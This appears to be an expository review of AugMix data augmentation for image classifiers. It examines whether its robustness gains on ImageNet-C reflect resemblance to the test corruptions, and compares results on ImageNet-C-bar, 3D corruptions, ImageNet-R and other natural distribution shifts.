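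2. Choose 100 training images and keep them fixed. For an alteration $t$, such as a rotation by 5°, average the change it makes to the features $\hat f$ of these images:

$$f(t) = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{x}\bigl(\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\bigr)$$

3. Draw 100 random versions of a corruption at one severity and average their feature changes. Call the result $\bar f_c$.
4. Draw 100,000 augmentations from the training method and compute $f(a)$ for each augmentation $a$.
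5. Take the distance from the corruption's average to the nearest augmentation:

$$d_{\text{MSD}} = \min_{a}\,\bigl\lVert f(a) - \bar f_c\bigr\rVert$$

Suppose there are only two features, and the average motion blur changes them by (2, 1). Three sampled augmentations change them by (2, 0.5), (−2, 1) and (0, −3). Their distances from the blur are 0.5, 4.0 and 4.5, so the minimal sample distance is 0.5. The average of the three augmentations is (0, −0.5), which is 2.5 away from the blur. Comparing averages would therefore miss how close the first augmentation is to the blur.

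A small experiment shows why the nearest sample matters more than the average. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, then tested them on impulse noise. If a share $q$ of the training images has impulse noise, the distance between the average of the training mixture and the average of the noise is $(1-q)$ times the distance between the two corruptions, so it grows steadily as the noise becomes rarer. The error and the minimal sample distance instead stayed low until almost none of the training images contained impulse noise.

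This is probably because networks can learn from rare examples. A full training run on CIFAR-10 uses about five million augmentations, so it should include about 50 that are as close to a corruption as the closest one in a sample of 100,000.

### The test on 512 sets of operations

AugMix's nine operations have $2^9 = 512$ possible subsets, including the empty one. Mintun and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet 40-2 with each subset and compared its error on every corruption in CIFAR-10-C with the minimal sample distance. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if the subsets have the same order by distance as by error, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated:

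| Family | Rank correlation between distance and error |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian 0.76, shot 0.83, impulse 0.90 |
| Blur | defocus 0.83, glass 0.69, motion 0.86, zoom 0.77 |
| Weather | snow 0.65, frost 0.66, fog 0.68, brightness 0.27 |
| Digital | contrast 0.66, elastic 0.77, pixelate 0.35, JPEG 0.33 |

The correlation is above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. Brightness is the clearest exception. Mintun and colleagues suggest that the network's features represent it poorly, because brightness is a single property that varies a lot between ordinary photographs. Using a different network to compute the features gave similar results. The distance between averages usually did not predict the error.

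Larger subsets produce more varied images, which might lower both the error and the distance to every corruption, so a correlation like this could arise even if resemblance had no effect. But variety alone would not explain why adding solarize to a subset brought it much closer to impulse noise and hardly any closer to motion blur, while adding horizontal translation did the reverse.

Another experiment kept the operations and the mixing the same and varied only how closely the augmentations resembled the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. Mintun and colleagues drew 100,000 AugMix augmentations, sorted them by their distance from those corruptions, and trained networks on selected parts of the list without the consistency loss. About 1,000 randomly selected augmentations were enough to match ordinary AugMix. About 100 of the closest ones were enough to beat it, but only by around one percentage point.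 Networks trained on the most distant augmentations did around five points worse.

This is stronger evidence than the correlations, although the most distant augmentations may do harm because they are also unusually destructive. The small gain from the closest ones suggests that ordinary AugMix already draws useful augmentations often enough, and that the many irrelevant ones do little damage.

The same pattern appears in published methods. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to part of an image, is close to the noise corruptions and also to glass blur, which shuffles neighbouring pixels. The similarity to glass blur would not be apparent from the corruption names alone.

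### How ImageNet-C-bar was built

If resemblance matters, a method's advantage should shrink on corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues built a second test set, ImageNet-C-bar, to check this. Its name is written with a line over the C that often disappears when the text is copied, which makes the two sets appear to have the same name.

They began with 30 new corruptions, adapted from common image filters and noise patterns, and kept them weak enough for people to recognise the objects. From these they sampled 100,000 candidate test sets of ten corruptions each. They required an ordinarily trained network to have nearly the same average error on each candidate set as on ImageNet-C, because otherwise the search would have favoured the most destructive corruptions.

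For every corruption in a candidate set, they measured the distance to the nearest corruption in ImageNet-C, this time using averages for both. They repeated the sampling several times and kept the ten corruptions that contributed most to the distance:

- Four add irregular patterns: blue noise, brown noise, Perlin noise and plasma noise.
- Two add regular waves: single-frequency noise and concentric sine waves.
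- The other four are a checkerboard that hides parts of the image, sparkles, inverse sparkles, and the distortion of light seen through moving water.

CIFAR-10-C-bar comes from the same procedure, but its list of corruptions is partly different. It includes circular motion blur, ripples and chromatic aberration, which misaligns the colour channels.

Mintun and colleagues selected the corruptions using only ordinarily trained networks, and they fixed the procedure before looking at results for any augmentation method, so they did not choose the corruptions to make AugMix look bad.

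### AugMix on the new corruptions

All the networks in the next table are ResNet-50s. The errors are plain percentages, not mCE, and the gains are in percentage points over standard training:

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
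| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method loses part of its advantage on the new benchmark. AugMix keeps 60% of its gain, while Patch Gaussian, which has almost the same error on ImageNet-C, keeps only an eighth. ANT, which trains on adversarially chosen noise, is slightly ahead of AugMix on the original benchmark but behind it on the new one. AugMix's gain falls by 3.6 points, much more than the variation between the five training runs.

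On CIFAR-10, standard training has an error of 27.0% on the original corruptions and 27.1% on the new ones. AugMix's error is 11.1% and 16.0%, so its advantage falls from 15.9 to 11.1 points. The paper's main table gives the increase in AugMix's error as 5.9 points, but the correct figure, 4.9, appears in the appendix.

These are probably results for the full method, since 11.1% is close to the original error with the consistency loss.

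The new corruptions do not seem harder in general. Mintun and colleagues also tested five networks whose accuracy comes mainly from other things, such as better architectures or far more training data. Three did better on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, one did about the same, and one was 1.1 points worse.

### Where the remaining gain comes from

AugMix's average gain of 5.3 points on ImageNet-C-bar is very uneven:

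| Corruption | Standard error | AugMix error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue noise | 68.6 | 43.2 | 25.4 |
| Single-frequency noise | 79.0 | 67.4 | 11.6 |
| Concentric sine waves | 84.7 | 76.3 | 8.4 |
| Water distortion | 42.8 | 39.2 | 3.6 |
| Checkerboard | 49.4 | 46.1 | 3.3 |
| Perlin noise | 34.3 | 32.4 | 1.9 |
| Inverse sparkles | 76.7 | 76.4 | 0.3 |
| Sparkles | 32.4 | 32.3 | 0.1 |
| Plasma noise | 71.7 | 72.2 | −0.5 |
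| Brown noise | 37.5 | 38.8 | −1.3 |

Almost half of AugMix's total gain comes from blue noise. Blue noise may not belong in the set, since Mintun and colleagues concede that it is conceptually similar to impulse noise and that their measure may have missed this. Without it, AugMix's gain is 3.0 points. Most of that comes from the two wave patterns, and the average gain is only about one point on the other seven corruptions.

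The evidence from CIFAR-10-C-bar is more favourable. AugMix lowers the error on nine of the ten corruptions, and the average reduction is still 8.7 points excluding blue noise.

### Resemblance to the benchmark or general robustness

The shrinking gain is good evidence that AugMix's score on ImageNet-C overstates how well it handles unfamiliar damage, but the resemblance between its augmentations and the test corruptions may not be the only cause. Training on Stylized ImageNet lost two thirds of its gain, although repainted photographs look unlike any of the corruptions. Mintun and colleagues suspect that it mainly helps against fine-grained damage, which is less common in the new set. Researchers also tend to publish methods that score well on the current benchmark, which alone would make the average method look worse on a new one.

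The remaining gain shows that AugMix helps on corruptions outside ImageNet-C, but its images may resemble those corruptions too. Mintun and colleagues chose the new corruptions to differ from those in ImageNet-C, not from AugMix's images. On CIFAR-10-C-bar, the minimal sample distance still correlates strongly with error for many corruptions. AugMix may therefore succeed on the new corruptions, as on the old ones, because some of its images happen to look like them.

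Mintun and colleagues argue for broad augmentation on this basis. A method that produces many kinds of images is more likely to produce a few that resemble whatever corruption comes up later. Including unneeded kinds does little harm, as the experiment with sorted augmentations shows, while lacking a relevant kind does much more. On this view, augmentation makes networks robust by producing images that resemble the corruptions. That resemblance becomes a problem for evaluation when a method covers the benchmark well and other corruptions poorly, as Patch Gaussian does.

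### Later tests

*PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021), a later study led by AugMix's first author, used ImageNet-C-bar as a test. In that study, AugMix was trained without its consistency loss and lowered the error from 61.0% to 56.5%. Mixup did slightly better, at 55.0%, although AugMix was ahead of it on ImageNet-C. The PixMix method, which blends photographs with fractals and other intricate pictures, reached 44.3%. Fractals may resemble some of the patterns in ImageNet-C-bar, so this lead could also depend partly on resemblance.

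Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, took a different approach and made the corruptions more realistic. The fog in ImageNet-C ignores the layout of the scene. Kar and colleagues estimate the distance $d$ from the camera to each point and compute the foggy pixel as

$$I = R\,e^{-\beta d} + A\,(1 - e^{-\beta d})$$

where $R$ is the clean pixel, $A$ is the colour of the fog and $\beta$ sets its thickness. Distant objects fade more than near ones. In the same way, their motion blur smears near objects more than distant ones, and their defocus blur leaves part of the scene sharp.

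Methods rank in a broadly similar order on these images and on ImageNet-C, with some exceptions. ANT beats AugMix on ImageNet-C but only matches it on the 3D corruptions, and adding AugMix to DeepAugment helps much less on the 3D corruptions than on ImageNet-C. The collection also includes colour quantisation, which has the same effect as AugMix's posterize operation, so under the exclusion rule a test of AugMix should leave it out.

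Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio (2024), in *Fourier-basis functions to bridge augmentation gap*, tested ResNet-50 on all three sets. The results are accuracies in per cent:

| Training | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | 3D corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.6 | 39.2 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| AugMix | 74.7 | 43.4 | 44.6 | 41.9 |
| TrivialAugment | 75.9 | 43.4 | 41.8 | 44.7 |
| PRIME | 72.1 | 49.2 | 46.4 | 47.2 |

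AugMix and TrivialAugment are tied on ImageNet-C, but AugMix leads by 2.8 points on ImageNet-C-bar and trails by 2.8 points on the 3D corruptions.

Here AugMix's gain does not shrink on ImageNet-C-bar, contrary to the original finding. It is 4.7 points there and 4.2 on ImageNet-C. The results differ mostly on ImageNet-C, where Mintun and colleagues measured a gain of 8.9 points. On ImageNet-C-bar, the gains in the three studies are similar, at 5.3, 4.5 and 4.7 points, so it is reasonable to expect a gain of about five points for a ResNet-50. This does not hold for every network, since AugMix brought no improvement on any of the three sets when Vaish and colleagues trained the smaller ResNet-18.

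The results for PRIME fit the resemblance theory well. Modas and colleagues measured the average distance to the corruptions in ImageNet-C as 25.4 for clean images, 17.5 for AugMix and 7.7 for PRIME. If closeness to the benchmark explains PRIME's lead over AugMix, the lead should shrink on dissimilar corruptions. It falls from 5.8 points on ImageNet-C to 1.8 on ImageNet-C-bar. On the 3D corruptions, which overlap more with ImageNet-C, it is 5.3.

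### Holding out whole types of corruption

Mintun and colleagues compare the problem to ordinary machine learning, with the training operations as the training set and the corruptions as the test set. Both sets are tiny, since AugMix has nine operations and ImageNet-C has 15 corruptions. A method can therefore easily fit the benchmark by accident, even though the test contains millions of images.

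The usual remedy is to develop a method on one set and keep another for the final test. Here the two sets must contain different types of corruption, not just different photographs. The four extra corruptions that come with ImageNet-C for tuning are too similar to the other 15 to serve this purpose. Gaussian blur, for example, is close to defocus blur.

ImageNet-C-bar can serve as the final test only for methods whose augmentations do not resemble its corruptions. Vaish and colleagues' method adds regular waves to the training images, and two of the ten corruptions in ImageNet-C-bar are wave patterns. On ResNet-18, the method raised accuracy by 3.0 points on ImageNet-C, 2.2 on the 3D corruptions and 6.9 on ImageNet-C-bar. Reporting the error for each corruption separately would show how much of such a gain comes from the wave corruptions.

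## Results on ImageNet-R and other natural shifts

All the corruptions discussed so far were made by programs that alter ordinary photographs. In a natural shift, the test images differ from the training images without such editing, for example because an artist drew the object or an older camera took the picture. Hendrycks and colleagues tested AugMix on several natural shifts in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021), and these results are not in the original AugMix paper. Dan Hendrycks, Norman Mu and Justin Gilmer co-wrote both papers, so the later study is not an independent test of the method.

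### Collecting ImageNet-R

ImageNet-R contains 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, cartoons, sculptures, toys, embroidery and tattoos. ImageNet's annotators had instructions to collect only photographs, so the ImageNet training set contains very few renditions.

The 2021 team searched mainly on Flickr, with queries such as "lighthouse cartoon". Paid annotators selected the images that matched, and graduate students then checked the labels. The team also added line drawings from an existing collection. They used only 200 classes because renditions of some objects are scarce (strawberries are easier to find than radiators) and because annotators would struggle to tell some classes apart, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers in drawings.

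A rendition, unlike a corruption, gives the object itself a different surface, such as thread instead of fur, and a cartoon may also simplify or exaggerate the object's shape. None of AugMix's nine operations imitates an artistic style, although posterize produces flat areas of colour somewhat like those in a print.

The split between photographs in ImageNet and renditions in ImageNet-R is not perfect. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) sorted images by whether they preserve fine, natural texture. By this standard, at least 5% of ImageNet-R images are natural, and at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training images, or about 5,000, are renditions. This overlap gives every network trained on ImageNet the same small advantage, so it does not favour AugMix.

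### Error on renditions

The 2021 study reports these error rates in per cent. The ordinary images are ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes, and all networks except ResNet-152 are ResNet-50s:

| Training or network | Ordinary images | ImageNet-R | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9 | 63.9 | 56.0 |
| Pretraining on ten times as many labelled images | 7.0 | 62.8 | 55.8 |
| Speckle noise | 8.1 | 62.1 | 54.0 |
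| AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 51.8 |
| ResNet-152, standard training | 6.8 | 58.7 | 51.9 |
| Style transfer | 8.9 | 58.5 | 49.6 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 | 50.3 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 | 45.2 |
| Adversarial training | 25.1 | 68.6 | 43.5 |

AugMix lowered the error on renditions by 5.0 percentage points and on ordinary images by 0.8, which narrowed the gap between the two error rates from 56.0 to 51.8 points. The network still misclassified almost three in five renditions.

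The gap between a model's error on renditions and its error on ordinary photographs is misleading on its own. Adversarial training has the smallest gap in the table but the highest error on renditions, because its error on ordinary photographs is so high.

AugMix, style transfer and ResNet-152 perform almost equally well on renditions. Style transfer, the technique behind Stylized ImageNet, made the network worse on ordinary images, while AugMix made it better. ResNet-152 is slower to run than ResNet-50 because it has more than twice as many parameters, whereas AugMix adds computation only during training.

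Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested 48 ResNet-50s under identical conditions. Accuracy on ImageNet-R was 36.2% for the standard network and 41.0% for AugMix, which matches the 2021 errors to within a tenth of a point. Both studies almost certainly tested the same released networks, so the agreement confirms the measurements but doesn't show that a new training run would give the same gain. On ImageNet-Sketch, a set of about 50,000 sketches covering all 1,000 classes, accuracy was 24.1% for the standard network and 28.5% for AugMix.

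AugMix's 180 epochs of training probably account for little of the gain. In the same comparison, doubling PixMix's training from 90 to 180 epochs raised its accuracy on ImageNet-R by only 0.4 points.

### Separating AugMix from DeepAugment

DeepAugment, introduced in the 2021 study, passes each training photograph through a network that outputs images, such as one built to compress images or increase their resolution, while randomly distorting the network's weights and internal signals. This alters the photograph but usually leaves the object recognisable. The classifier trains on both the altered photographs and the originals.

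Combining AugMix with DeepAugment gave the lowest ResNet-50 error in the table, 53.2%. This is 10.7 points below standard training, while AugMix alone lowered the error by 5.0 points. Adding AugMix to DeepAugment lowered the error by 4.6 points, nearly as much as adding it to standard training, so the two methods seem to help in largely different ways.

The network trained with the combination also had the highest accuracy on ImageNet-R, 46.8%, of the 48 networks that Gavrikov and Keuper tested. On the larger ResNeXt-101, the combination lowered the error from 57.5% to 47.9%, but the 2021 study gives no result for AugMix alone on that network.

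### Blurry photographs, storefronts, clothing and ImageNet-A

The other natural shifts gave AugMix smaller gains:

| Test | Measure | Standard | AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real blurry photographs | error | 58.7% | 54.4% |
| Storefronts like those in training | error | 27.2% | 26.6% |
| Storefronts in France | error | 56.7% | 55.4% |
| Clothing like that in training | precision score | 77.6 | 80.4 |
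| Clothing under changed conditions | precision score | 55.1 | 57.3 |
| ImageNet-A | accuracy | 2.2% | 3.8% |

Real Blurry Images is a set of 1,000 Flickr photographs covering 100 ImageNet classes. It tests whether performance on the artificial blurs in ImageNet-C predicts performance on real ones. The supplement by Hendrycks and colleagues shows that it largely does, since methods rank in a similar order on both. It predicts the size of a gain less well. AugMix lowered the average error on the four artificial blurs by about 11 points, from 65% to 54%, but lowered the error on real blur by 4.3 points. With 1,000 images, each error rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so AugMix, DeepAugment (54.2%) and ResNet-152 (54.3%) are indistinguishable on this set.

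StreetView StoreFronts contains pictures of businesses in 20 categories, such as bakeries and pharmacies. The networks trained on 200,000 images taken in the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019 with a new camera system. In separate tests, changing the year or the camera hardly affected the error, but changing the country to France roughly doubled it. AugMix lowered the error by 1.3 points on French storefronts and by 0.6 points on storefronts like those in the training set. The other three augmentations in the comparison, including DeepAugment, raised the French error. Buildings and shop signs look different in France, and distorting North American photographs does not teach a network those differences.

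DeepFashion Remixed tests whether a network can still identify clothing when the garment's size, the viewpoint or the zoom changes, or when something hides part of the garment. An image can show several garments, so the metric is mean average precision, which is high when a network ranks images that contain a garment above those that do not. AugMix gained 2.8 points under the training conditions and 2.2 under the changed ones. The second gain is no larger than the first would suggest, and the same holds for the other methods.

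ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. AugMix raised accuracy by 1.6 points, compared with 3.9 for ResNet-152 and 9.2 for pretraining on ten times as many labelled images. This small gain depends on the choice of baseline. Gavrikov and Keuper measured an accuracy of 0.03% for the standard ResNet-50 and 1.85% for another trained without any special method. The first is presumably the network used to select the photographs, or a close copy of it.

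### The dispute over synthetic and natural shifts

The 2021 study was partly a reply to *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). In that paper, Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic changes, such as corruptions, rarely carried over to natural ones.

Their argument depends on separating robustness from accuracy. A network that does better on the usual ImageNet test normally does better on other photographs too, even if its training included nothing to make it robust. Taori and colleagues fitted a trend to 78 ordinary networks that predicts accuracy under a shift from accuracy on the usual test. They call the difference from this prediction effective robustness:

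$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta\bigl(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{usual}}(f)\bigr)$$

Here $f$ is the network and $\beta$ is the trend. If the trend predicts 60% accuracy under a shift and a network reaches 63%, its effective robustness is three percentage points. A method can have positive effective robustness and still be useless, because it may lower accuracy both with and without the shift. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure how much a method changes accuracy under the shift, which they call relative robustness.

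One study found that AugMix raised ResNet-50's average accuracy on corrupted images from 41.6% to 50.8%. On ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs collected in the same way as the original test set, its effective robustness was −0.5 points, compared with −0.8 for the standard network, so it did no better on these photographs than an ordinary network of similar accuracy. Across all networks with special training or extra data, the correlation between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, but it did not always work.

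Hendrycks and colleagues replied that augmentation clearly helps on ImageNet-R and on real blurry photographs, two sets of unedited images. They also questioned the earlier tests, which change many things at once. Accuracy drops by 11 to 14 points from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, but they cite an estimate by Engstrom and colleagues that correcting for bias in how ImageNetV2 was collected reduces the drop to 3.6 points. If that estimate is right, a robustness method had little lost accuracy to recover on ImageNetV2.

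Taori and colleagues wrote that existing methods gave little or no improvement on the natural shifts then available, and the storefront and clothing results in the 2021 study fit that conclusion. The reply refutes the broader claim that augmentation can never help on natural shifts, which they did not make.

Taori and colleagues later added ImageNet-R to their tests and confirmed the main result. The ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 10.2 points on ImageNet-R. DeepAugment provided no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or on ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes.

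The 10.2-point figure is for AugMix combined with DeepAugment, but the 2021 results allow a rough estimate for AugMix alone. A ResNet-101 with standard training has the same error on the 200 ordinary classes as the AugMix ResNet-50, 7.1%, but its error on renditions is 60.7%, compared with 58.9% for AugMix. By this estimate, any equally accurate network would gain about 3.2 of AugMix's 5.0 points, and only the other 1.8 are additional robustness. The estimate relies on a single comparison network, so it could easily be off by a point or more. The same method gives about 10.7 points for the combination with DeepAugment, close to the 10.2 from the full trend.

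Much of the disagreement disappears when the shifts are considered separately. Among networks that use robustness methods other than adversarial training, Taori and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNet-R. For augmentation methods, a good result on ImageNet-C is therefore a reasonable sign of a good result on renditions, but a poor predictor of results on new photographs, foreign buildings or unusual viewpoints.

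### The texture-bias account

Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the gains on ImageNet-R to reduced texture bias. According to this idea, which Geirhos and colleagues popularised in 2019, networks trained on ImageNet recognise objects mainly by surface patterns such as fur, whereas people rely on shape. A cartoon cat has no fur, so the network fails to recognise it. Augmentations that distort texture make it less reliable during training, which pushes the network to use shape.

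The usual test shows the network images with conflicting clues, such as the outline of a bear filled with the texture of clocks. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture. People score 0.96. Gavrikov and Keuper's measurements for four ResNet-50s fit the account:

| Training | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.21 | 36.2% |
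| AugMix | 0.30 | 41.0% |
| DeepAugment | 0.39 | 42.3% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 0.52 | 46.8% |

Gavrikov and Keuper found apparent counterexamples to the idea that networks recognize renditions better when they rely on shape rather than texture. A network trained only on Stylized ImageNet had a shape bias of 0.81 but an accuracy of 40.2% on ImageNet-R, slightly below AugMix. PyTorch's newer standard ResNet-50 had a shape bias of only 0.17 but reached 41.6%.

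These examples are weaker evidence than they seem because the networks also differ in general accuracy. The first is only 60.2% accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so 40.2% on renditions is unusually good for it. The second reaches 80.3% on ordinary photographs, which may explain its result on renditions. Comparing NoisyMix with PRIME avoids this problem because both have an ordinary accuracy of about 77%. They also have the same shape bias, 0.32, but NoisyMix is 3.6 points more accurate on ImageNet-R, so something other than shape bias must account for that difference.

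The conflict test may itself exaggerate the role of texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that its texture often fills the background as well as the object, and that it carries colour and pieces of outline from the other class. They instead weakened one clue at a time and measured how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept:

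| Change to the image | People | Standard ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, modern training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing away texture | 98% | 80% | 87% |
| Shuffling a 3×3 grid of pieces | 97% | 83% | 94% |
| Shuffling a 6×6 grid of pieces | 76% | 28% | 62% |

The larger pieces keep parts of the object intact but not its overall outline, while the smaller ones break up the parts too. Burgert and colleagues conclude that standard networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel, rather than on texture.

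This seriously challenges the texture account but doesn't refute it. By the study's own measure, the smoothing removed only about half of the texture. Shuffling also adds artificial edges between the pieces, which could themselves confuse a network. A ResNet-50 already classified most of the test images with high confidence.

If networks rely on local shape, ImageNet-R is still hard, because cartoons and toys change the form of eyes, ears and wheels as well as their surface. AugMix could then help by shearing and overlaying those parts rather than by disturbing texture. Applying Burgert and colleagues' tests to networks trained with and without AugMix would help distinguish the two explanations. Neither explains the results on French storefronts, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that robustness involves more than texture.

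### Large pretrained models and renditions in web data

Large pretrained models do far better on ImageNet-R than any ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet alone, and they are still improving. *DINOv3* reports scoring 10 points higher on ImageNet-R than its predecessor, DINOv2. In the 2021 study, pretraining a ResNeXt-101 on about a billion Instagram images lowered its ImageNet-R error from 57.5% to 24.2%, a much larger improvement than DeepAugment and AugMix achieved on the same network.

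But people post many drawings and paintings on Instagram, so that network's training images may have included renditions. Pretraining on the larger version of ImageNet, with about 14 million labelled images, lowered ResNet-50's error by only 1.1 points.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested the effect of renditions in the training data directly. They started with LAION-200M, a collection of about 200 million images from the web, and estimated that between 8% and 14% of them are renditions. They then trained several versions of CLIP, a model that learns from images and their captions, on 57 million images each. The accuracies, averaged over several test sets of each kind, were:

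| Training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.6% | 40.7% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |

Removing renditions from the training data nearly halved accuracy on renditions but hardly affected accuracy on natural images. The relative loss was similar for training sets from 4 to 57 million images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect a similar loss with larger sets but did not train on any.

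ImageNet-R therefore tests different things in a web-trained model and an AugMix network. The web-trained model has probably seen many drawings of dogs, whereas the AugMix network was trained almost entirely on photographs. For someone building a classifier for drawings, the CLIP results suggest collecting drawings for the training set before relying on augmentation.
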